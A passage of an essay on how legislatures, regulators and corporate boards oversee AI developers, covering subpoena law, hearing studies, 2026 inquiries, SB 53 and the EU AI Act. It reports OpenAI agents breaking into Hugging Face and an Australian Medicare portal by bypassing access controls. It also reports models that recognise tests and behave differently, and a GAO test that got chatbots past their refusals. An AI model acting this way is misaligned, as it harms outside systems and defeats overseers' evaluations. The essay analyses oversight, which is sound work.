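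The Supreme Court limited Congress's power to investigate in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a union organiser, had told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but would not name people who he thought had left it. The court overturned his conviction for contempt of Congress, mainly because the committee had not explained what it was investigating, so he could not judge whether its questions were relevant. The court added that Congress may not expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A committee that asked how a company tested a dangerous model could easily name a law that the answer might improve, but it would find it harder to justify demanding everything the company's researchers had ever written to one another.

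In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether it had asked for more than it needed, how well it had explained its legislative purpose, and how heavily the demand would burden the president. The court wrote this test for presidents, but *Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues, 2026), lists the limit on breadth among the requirements for any valid subpoena, so an AI company's lawyers would probably try to use it.

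The other defences would not help such a company much. Armstrong and colleagues explain that individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves but companies mostly cannot. Committees usually respect the confidentiality of legal advice, but they do not accept that they have to. The guide does not list trade secrecy as a defence. A committee could therefore demand the details of model architecture that Anthropic keeps from its embedded assessors. It could also question staff under oath, as committees have done since 1798.

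A witness who deliberately ignores a valid congressional subpoena commits criminal contempt, which carries one to twelve months in prison. Congress cannot prosecute the witness itself, so it refers the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to act. The department declined in 2024, when the House referred its own head, Attorney General Merrick Garland. Armstrong and colleagues consider criminal contempt largely ineffective when the administration supports the witness or does not care. Either chamber can instead ask a federal court to order the witness to comply.

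The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) describes how a chief executive defied a Senate subpoena. On 25 July 2024, a Senate committee subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, who ran the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care. He did not appear at the hearing, and about two months after the subpoena the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in contempt. He sued the committee, claiming that it had violated his right against self-incrimination, and resigned from his job. The Senate's actions added to the pressure on him but did not secure his testimony.

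Contempt cases can take years. The House subpoenaed Peter Navarro, a former White House adviser, in 2022, and an appeals court upheld his contempt conviction in July 2026. Most subpoena recipients instead negotiate over which documents to hand over and when. An AI company that wanted to release a model could negotiate for several weeks without refusing anything.

### Committees in Britain and Australia

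Committees of the British House of Commons can also summon people and papers, but they have little practical means of punishing those who refuse. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned a non-member since the nineteenth century. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to answer a committee's questions about Facebook in person, and a British summons could not compel him to attend while he was in California.

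The same committee had more success with Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, who had access to internal Facebook documents. While he was visiting London, a Commons official delivered an order to his hotel. Kramer handed over the documents, and the committee published many of them even though a Californian court had sealed them. British committees would therefore find it easier to question Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than a developer whose executives can avoid the country.

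Australia's Parliament has clearer penalties. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. In 2024, the chair of a Senate inquiry into supermarket prices warned the chief executive of Woolworths that he could go to prison if he kept avoiding a question about the company's profitability. The maximum company fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, but its chief executive would probably take a prison sentence seriously. The Act also forbids punishing a witness for giving evidence, which would protect an employee whose testimony contradicted management.

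British and Australian governments usually have a majority in the lower house, so when they accept a committee's recommendation, they can often make it law faster than Congress could. The same majority makes it easy for them to ignore a committee's inconvenient findings.

### Inspecting and waiting for complaints

Members of the SSC may get a report from OpenAI's executives within days and without a subpoena, but they cannot put anyone under oath. Legislators can, but before a disaster they seldom know which documents to demand. Congressional investigators uncovered detailed Boeing test results and JPMorgan trading records only after the crashes and the losses.

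In a 1984 article summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways that legislators find out about problems. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, making visits and holding hearings, much as a city might inspect every restaurant. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up a system that helps citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, then respond to the complaints, much as a city might wait for reports of food poisoning.

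McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected would rather respond to complaints ("fire alarms") than routinely inspect agencies ("police patrols"). Patrols use up legislators' time on agencies that may be behaving well, whereas a complaint identifies a problem that some voters already care about. The theory does not explain the many hearings that Congress holds without a complaint.

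Oversight that relies on people reporting problems works well when victims can see the harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A questionable test inside an AI company has no victims yet. The only people who could report it are employees, whom the company can dismiss, and perhaps an assessor it invited.

### Agencies have discretion too

Legislators who want regular patrols usually create an agency to carry them out, and then have to oversee the agency. The agency's staff soon know more than the legislators, who are then in the same position as the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Scholars have long disagreed about the consequences. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that thinks experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, and another that trusts oversight to prevent this.

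Congress can in theory correct an agency by passing another law. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, show why this often fails even if legislators know exactly what the agency did. Suppose a law requires AI developers to wait between the last safety test and release, and lets an agency decide how long. The House would like 30 days, the Senate 60 and the president 90. They pass the law on the understanding that the agency will choose 60, but it chooses 40. The Senate and the president object, but the House prefers 40 days to 60 and refuses to pass a correction.

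The agency could choose any period from 30 to 90 days without provoking a new law, because any change would make the House, the Senate or the president worse off. If it chose 20 days, all three would want a longer wait. But the House prefers 30 days, so it would reject anything over 40 as worse than 20. The new law would therefore require 30 to 40 days, well short of the original 60, although nobody had changed their mind. The example assumes that the agency acts only once and that Congress cannot override a veto. McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings would be more complicated.

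They conclude that legislators have to control an agency before it makes decisions, by setting its procedures. A law can settle what evidence the agency must consider, who has to prove what, and who can block a decision. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record and explain the basis for its air pollution rules. With the right procedures, the people a law is meant to help can defend their own interests, so legislators do not have to watch the agency.

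The same method could work on AI developers. A missing safety test would delay a model's release if the law required the company to prove the model safe first, but it would help the company if an agency had to prove the model dangerous.

Agency procedures do not always favour the people legislators meant to help. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied a reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency had to publish its plans and invite comments, and it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. AI companies would have as much reason as those doctors to comment on a draft rule, and they would have more lawyers to prepare their comments.

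### Whether hearings change anything

The best evidence on oversight hearings concerns government agencies. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected more than 14,000 cases from 1991 to 2012 in which an official watchdog or a leading newspaper's editorial page had criticised an agency. He matched problems that led to a hearing within a year with problems that did not, based on eleven factors such as the subject, press attention and the political views of those involved. Similar criticism of the same agency recurred the following year in 33.3% of the cases with a hearing and 40.9% of those without.

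If hearings caused that difference, they prevented about eight recurrences in every hundred cases. Feinstein could not account for everything that might differ between the two groups, such as whether a problem mattered to important donors. His measure also depends on critics continuing to complain, so an agency would appear to have improved if they lost interest after the hearing.

One of his examples had mixed results. Congress had ordered the American road safety regulator to require systems that warn drivers about underinflated tyres, and to build a database of vehicle defects. At a hearing in February 2002, members criticised the regulator for being late with both. It finished the first phase of the database that year. It also issued a tyre rule, but the rule let carmakers monitor a single tyre, and a court struck it down. The regulator was still working on a replacement in September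 2004, almost three years after the original deadline.

In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) studied government payments made to the wrong people or in the wrong amounts, a problem that both parties want to solve. After officials from an agency testified about such payments, its error rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or nearly 0.2 when Ban and Hill analysed individual programmes. The average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite two decades of hearings and five statutes. The results also depended on the method. One alternative calculation put the average improvement after a hearing at 1.5 points, and another showed no substantial effect.

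Ban and Hill also noticed that the measured error rate tended to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials had started looking harder for errors. An AI company might similarly report more incidents after a hearing, and legislators would be wrong to treat that as a sign of failure.

Neither study covers private companies. Agencies have to ask Congress for money every year, so they have more reason than companies to please it. A company whose customers and investors are watching might fear bad publicity more than an agency would. On balance, the studies suggest that a hearing has a modest effect on the particular problem it addresses. They do not support relying on hearings to prevent something that must never happen.

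### Who can remove the overseers

American voters can replace the entire House of Representatives every two years, and AI companies cannot dismiss members of Congress. House members vote in public, and their rivals have a strong incentive to point out what they missed. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors.

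An AI company can help to defeat a legislator in an election. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of a new political fund called Leading the Future. It started with more than $100 million to spend on elections, while a winning campaign for the House typically costs a few million. If such a fund spends heavily against one legislator who proposes strict rules, others may hesitate to propose them.

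Companies also have influence because legislators need their knowledge. Congress stopped funding its own technology advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and other congressional agencies have taken over some of its work. But when a member needs to know quickly whether a proposed test is feasible, the people best able to answer may work for the companies that would have to run it.

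Competition between parties gives legislators a reason to investigate, but not always for the public's benefit. Ban and Hill cite research showing that Congress holds more oversight hearings when different parties control it and the presidency. They also cite the House inquiry into the 2012 attack on the American consulate in Benghazi, which many people saw as an attempt to damage Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Partisan questioning can still be useful. Napolio and Rezaee (2023), in *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, argue that ideologically extreme members have the most incentive to take part in oversight, including serious oversight.

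The majority party controls most subpoenas, so the Democrats who questioned Sam Altman about his dismissed researchers will gain the power to demand an answer only because of elections unrelated to OpenAI.

### A disputed test ten days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a finished model in ten days. In the last safety test, the model refused 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company's standard is 90%. An evaluator reads the model's reasoning and finds that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. She suspects it would refuse real criminals less often. Repeating the test with better-disguised requests would take three weeks. The research lead thinks she is speculating and wants to launch on time.

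She takes her concern to the staff advisory group, which recommends a delay. The chief executive can reject it. The board's safety committee could overrule him, but its members might learn from their briefing only that the model scored 95% and passed. If she writes to a senator instead, the senator's staff will need a few days to understand the issue and will probably send the company a letter. The company can take two weeks to answer, and by then the model is on sale.

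| Person or body | Learn of the dispute before launch? | Stop the launch? | Punish the company or its leaders afterwards? | Who could remove them for trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Yes | No | No, though she could go public | Her managers |
| Staff advisory group | Yes, if she or her team reports it | No, it can only advise | No | The chief executive |
| Board safety committee with a veto | Only if executives or staff mention it | Yes | It could press the board to dismiss executives | The other directors, or whoever elects them |
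| Trust that elects directors | Only if the company or a director mentions it | Only through its directors | It could replace its directors | The other trustees, or anyone able to override the trust |
| Embedded assessor | Yes, if the test falls within the agreed scope | No | It could publish criticism, within the agreed terms | The company, by ending the arrangement |
| Legislative committee | Probably only through a leak | No | Through public hearings, and contempt proceedings if witnesses defy it | Voters, or party leaders who control committee seats |
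| Whole legislature | Probably only through a leak | Only by passing a law, which would take too long | It could change the law for later releases | Voters |
| Agency with power to approve models, if a statute created one | Yes, if companies had to submit disputed results | Yes | Yes, with fines or a recall | Elected leaders, who could also cut its budget |

The evaluator learns of the problem first but is the easiest for the company to remove, while legislators, the hardest to remove, would probably learn of it last. An approval agency would combine early knowledge with independence from the company, but its staff would need to understand the evaluator's objection and be willing to delay a valuable product because of it. At the Federal Aviation Administration, managers sometimes overruled specialists who wanted to delay Boeing's products.

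Congress also could not make the release a crime after the fact, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Congressional committees could still find out who had known about the evaluator's doubts, and Congress could then require every developer to use disguised tests. The requirement would not help the victims of the first model, but it would cover the next model from every company, including companies whose own committees had never thought of the problem.

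### Public power and private knowledge

If the company released the model on time and the evaluator turned out to have been wrong, many people would still object that a private company had decided, on its own authority, how much danger everyone else should face.

Rost uses two principles from political philosophy that help explain the objection. The first is that legitimate decisions rest on reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept. The second is that nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives, even if they use it kindly. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any moment is insecure even if he never does. On this view, a company cannot make its power legitimate by reviewing itself carefully, because it chooses the reviewers and can replace them. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the FDA's and the voluntary commitments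 of AI companies, and found that they fell short on these two principles more consistently than on the practical ability to correct a system. The ratings are one author's judgement of six cases, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

Companies can reply that they make decisions affecting the public all the time, and that nobody elects the engineers who design car brakes. But those engineers work within legal standards they did not write, and courts can make a carmaker pay for defects. A company could also argue that legislators who have not regulated something have chosen to leave it to business. That is sometimes true, but often they have not acted because one chamber blocked the other or because nobody told them there was anything to decide.

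The better argument for self-review is that only insiders know enough. Legislators who do not understand a test might ban the wrong thing, or require a precaution that is outdated before it takes effect. Rost's analysis partly supports this argument, since he thinks oversight depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate what it oversees. He also points out that some recent models recognise tests and change their behaviour, so even complete access to a model's workings may not settle whether it is safe. Insiders face this difficulty too, and if they don't know enough either, the company has less claim to decide alone. In the example, the evaluator and the research lead have the same transcripts and disagree about what they mean.

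Outsiders can also limit the use of a system they do not fully understand. Rost describes a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The state's supreme court could not examine the program's trade-secret method. The court let judges keep using the program but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence.

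Legislatures also have a legitimacy problem, because a model released in California can harm people in countries that elect nobody to Congress. Congress still answers to far more of the people at risk than a company's directors do. A safety committee also decides some questions that are not technical. The evaluator and her colleagues are the best judges of whether the model recognised the test, but they have no special standing to decide whether the public should accept a tool that helps with one criminal request in twenty.

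## What legislatures have done about AI developers

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its rules. That September, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published an outline of such a system, but Congress did not enact it. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but Congress did little in response, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

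In 2023, the senators asked about dangers nobody had yet seen. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, legislators could ask what particular people at OpenAI had known and done.

### What Congress asked OpenAI

Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the break-in by 24 August. The company supplied some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

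Hawley, who by then chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked for much more. On 9 September he sent Altman 16 questions and demanded answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble, and requested a list of every time since the company's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He also demanded records of OpenAI's policies and procedures, as Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports.

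Hawley accused OpenAI of letting tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. He cited the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers did not determine when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's technical report is stronger evidence for his accusation, because it confirms that on-call staff let the tests continue in June. It does not explain why they did, so Hawley was asking for information that outsiders did not have.

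An OpenAI spokesman answered the first press questions by pointing to the report the company had already published, and no fuller reply to Hawley appears to have become public. Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators questioned outside experts instead. Chris Painter, METR's president, told them that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

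The inquiry's main result so far is a plan for a bill. Hawley wants companies that design agents recklessly to pay for the damage those agents do, and wants prosecutors to be able to charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Users who deploy agents recklessly would also be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Researchers could still run whatever they liked under such a law, but some choices would become more expensive. The law would also give a company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing down their doubts, because a memo about a risky test could later prove recklessness.

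### A city council and a federal watchdog

The New York City Council got further than the Senate in one respect, because representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath at its hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend, despite a subpoena from the council.

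The witnesses were mostly policy staff, who could describe safety measures but had probably not made any release decisions. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. The witnesses may have been answering honestly, since the companies' safety frameworks do not quantify it either, but anyone could have learned this by reading the frameworks.

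The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. All four chatbots at first refused dangerous requests, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older model and that its newer ones were safer. Hassan plans hearings in the new Congress.

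Covert testing gives legislators evidence that company executives have not selected, and any legislature with a small technical staff could copy the method. But it works only on products the public can use, so it could not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which was never publicly available.

### The Australian inquiry

The most productive inquiry took place in Australia, where Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August 2026. The government did not yet know that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites, a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed the portal's access controls and retrieved files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

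The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear before the committee. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a hearing on 6 October. Members asked why OpenAI had taken so long to tell Australia about the breach. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He added that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for its slow response to the Hugging Face break-in.

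Kwon also agreed that the Australian agency might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to improving model alignment, a share that its safety researchers had argued about for years. In 2023, OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the much smaller amount of computing power it had then. The committee could not check the new figure, but OpenAI has now given it to a parliament.

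In November, Senator Fatima Payman asked the government for its correspondence about the breach, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, according to these documents, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 29 days before the company told anyone in Australia. OpenAI then sent an email, at 2.42 am, to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

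These documents came from the government's files. Parliament learned about a foreign company's conduct without ordering the company to produce anything, because the company had written to an agency that answers to Parliament. Legislators elsewhere could get information the same way wherever a developer is required to report to a regulator and does so.

The inquiry also led to proposals faster than Congress did:

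- On 12 October, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to make early access for security agencies a condition of training models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).
- On 10 November, the government announced mandatory safety requirements and a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models.
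- The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains.

None of this is law yet, but the government plans legislation for 2027. It also accepted the 18 recommendations of a separate official review, but under these, officials would only "consider" a reporting duty and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

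OpenAI changed its conduct sooner. Kwon said the company would now tell affected organisations immediately, even before it understood what had happened, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. The hearing was only partly responsible for the change, because OpenAI told New South Wales the week before the hearing, when it was already under pressure from the government and the press.

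Australia had advantages that the Senate lacked. An agent had broken into an Australian government system, OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in the country, and committee members from different parties agreed on what to ask for. Kwon supported a mandatory reporting rule, which would spare OpenAI from setting its own standard for when to notify people.

A company has less reason to look for incidents if each report may lead to a fine, so the committee recommended that regulators should not be able to base penalties on what a company is required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still penalise it for anything they found out independently. Airlines and hospitals have similar arrangements for reporting mistakes. The drawback is that a company could escape punishment for a reckless test by being the first to report it, unless investigators could prove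 the recklessness from other evidence.

### Laws already in force

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about developers of the most powerful AI models, and Australia is moving to do the same. The existing laws identify these developers partly by how many calculations they used to train a model.

| Law | Takes effect | Main companies covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
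|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California, since amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
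| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 mainly limits a company's discretion over what it discloses. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model at release. The framework must cover risks from internal deployment, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The law does not let the state stop a training run or a release. Executives still have the same choices, but these requirements make it harder for them to act unnoticed.

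As signed in September 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but defines these narrowly, mostly by results such as death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that neither was reportable, although both are the kind of early warning that a reporting law should cover.

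Europe's law gives officials more power. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Its fines can also be much larger. A fine of 3% of revenue would be €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. Information Age reports that OpenAI spends $500,000 a day searching its records for misaligned behaviour, so California's maximum equals about two days of that spending.

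Providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets criteria they did not choose. The code also asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may find it hard to enforce this for a prototype that a company never sells.

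These laws are hard to judge because they have seen little enforcement. The Commission has had its powers only since August 2026, and it does not seem to have fined any developer of general-purpose models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. He sued the company in November. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. Attorneys general from 15 other states have also asked OpenAI for information, which shows that officials can investigate an AI developer without a special statute.

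### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which could matter more than its fines. A developer may not punish a safety employee for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

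A large developer must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, give anyone who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore have a legal right to hear about these reports, regardless of company policy.

The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrate gaps in this protection. It covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not conversations with outside safety organisations. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to them, so SB 53 might not have helped him even if everything he said was true and important. A researcher who thinks an experiment is unwise, but cannot connect it to a catastrophe or a broken rule, also has little protection. The three-month wait is also long when a model may go on sale within a week.

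### A law that enforces the company's own rules

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, which the company writes and can change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause could keep its promise by discussing one, even if it never paused.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing any model that refuses fewer than 95% of dangerous requests, and a new model refuses 92%. Releasing the model under that rule would risk a fine. The company can instead lower the standard to 90%, release the model the next day, and publish the amended framework with its reasons within the 30 days that SB 53 allows. Customers would be using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could learn that the rule had changed. The company would still have to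 avoid false or misleading statements about its risks, but it could accurately explain that competitors had lower standards without misleading anyone.

SB 53 may discourage strict promises. A company that commits to a precise limit can be fined for missing it, while a rival with a vague framework is much less likely to be fined. A lawyer advising a developer would now prefer a promise that leaves room for judgement. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that it had the law in mind.

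The law is still useful. Before SB 53, a company could publish no framework or quietly replace one. Now critics can compare versions and read the reasons for each change, and a prosecutor can at least enforce the clearly worded promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because SB 53 had made OpenAI's policy a legal duty. Legislators could keep this approach and close the easiest loophole by applying a weakened rule only to models whose testing starts after the company publishes it.

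An independent audit would help establish whether a company had kept its promises. Illinois' SB 315 requires one every year from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The SaferAI study found that seven of the twelve companies it examined had made no commitments on internal audit, so an outside auditor may be the first person whose job is to check their compliance. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework must pass a company that keeps a weak promise. The EU's approach is stronger because the Commission can find a framework inadequate even if the company has followed it fully.

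### Requiring a safety committee by law

A legislature could also let companies set their own standards but decide who inside them must apply those standards. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of the board. They conclude that the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are full of conflicts of interest, and they present legislation as a way to deal with the problems that led to those structures. The requirement would apply to an ordinary start-up, where investors take seats on the board and help choose the managers, without its founders having to invent a trust or a controlling nonprofit. It would also have applied to xAI after it dropped its benefit corporation status.

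However, a rule for start-ups would not cover Google or Meta. It would also be hard to impose through company law, which each US state sets for itself, because a company could avoid Delaware's rule by reincorporating in another state.

Congress avoided that problem when it required companies to have audit committees. After accounting frauds bankrupted Enron and WorldCom, it passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to companies with shares listed in the United States, wherever they are incorporated. Each company's audit committee must consist only of independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must have a channel for anonymous complaints from employees, and the company must pay for any lawyers and experts the committee needs. Companies controlled by a founder or trust cannot opt out. Nasdaq's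 exemption for such companies, which Anthropic has used, does not cover the audit committee.

A safety committee with the same powers would choose the outside assessors, agree with them on what they could see, and receive their reports. At present, management at OpenAI and Anthropic negotiates these terms with the people who will assess its work. The committee could also hire its own experts to read a test report, so it would depend less on the executives' summary.

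The evidence on audit committees supports some of these features better than others. In a 2005 review, the legal scholar Roberta Romano found that most studies showed no benefit from making an audit committee completely independent, though the results for committees with a financial expert were more encouraging. April Klein, an accounting researcher, found in 2002 that companies with a majority of outside directors on their audit committees showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings, but that making every member an outsider seemed to add little. Like the research on banks' risk officers, these studies are limited because the companies chose their own arrangements, and honest managers may simply prefer independent directors.

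For AI companies, this suggests that a law should require expertise at least as firmly as independence. A committee of outsiders who cannot interpret an evaluation would pass a test of independence but still have to take the staff's word for what it shows. But a former accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, so expertise does not guarantee that directors will ask the right questions or get true answers.

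Critics of a mandatory committee can also object that a company may comply only formally, giving the committee a charter, four meetings a year and no decisions to make, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict. The law could reduce this risk by giving the committee specific duties, such as approving internal deployment of a model above a certain capability, and by requiring staff to send it any unresolved objection. It would then be possible to check what the committee had done as well as whether it existed.

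Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Sarbanes–Oxley was expensive mainly because it required companies to test their financial controls, which burdened small companies most. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small AI developers, but it could miss one that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

Political interference is a more serious worry. A government that could set committee members' qualifications or define safety could use the committee to punish a company for opinions its models express. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free from what he called "woke" ideology. That order concerned purchasing, but it shows how easily a dispute about a model's politics can become an official requirement. To reduce this risk, a law could limit the committee to physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control,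 and let the company choose the members. But the company would then be choosing its own overseers again, and a founder with most of the votes could choose agreeable ones.

### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of powerful AI models. Mother Jones reported in September that most of the bills had not reached a committee vote. Apart from Hawley's, the best-known proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. This would take the decision to start training away from executives.

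OpenAI said in September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. At the New York hearing, Google's representative supported a comprehensive federal framework. A national standard would be simpler for developers than many different state laws, but it could replace those laws with weaker requirements. Hawley objects to any plan that would give companies a role in writing the regulations or exempt them from competition law so they could coordinate.

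Attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had apparently not passed an override by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force.

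AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans share the Democrats' concerns about AI, but that even after Democrats take over Congress in January, they will have to get any new law past Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Democrats can use their new committee majorities sooner, because subpoenas do not need his approval. They could begin with questions OpenAI has not publicly answered, including why its staff let the June test continue and what the three researchers it dismissed had done.
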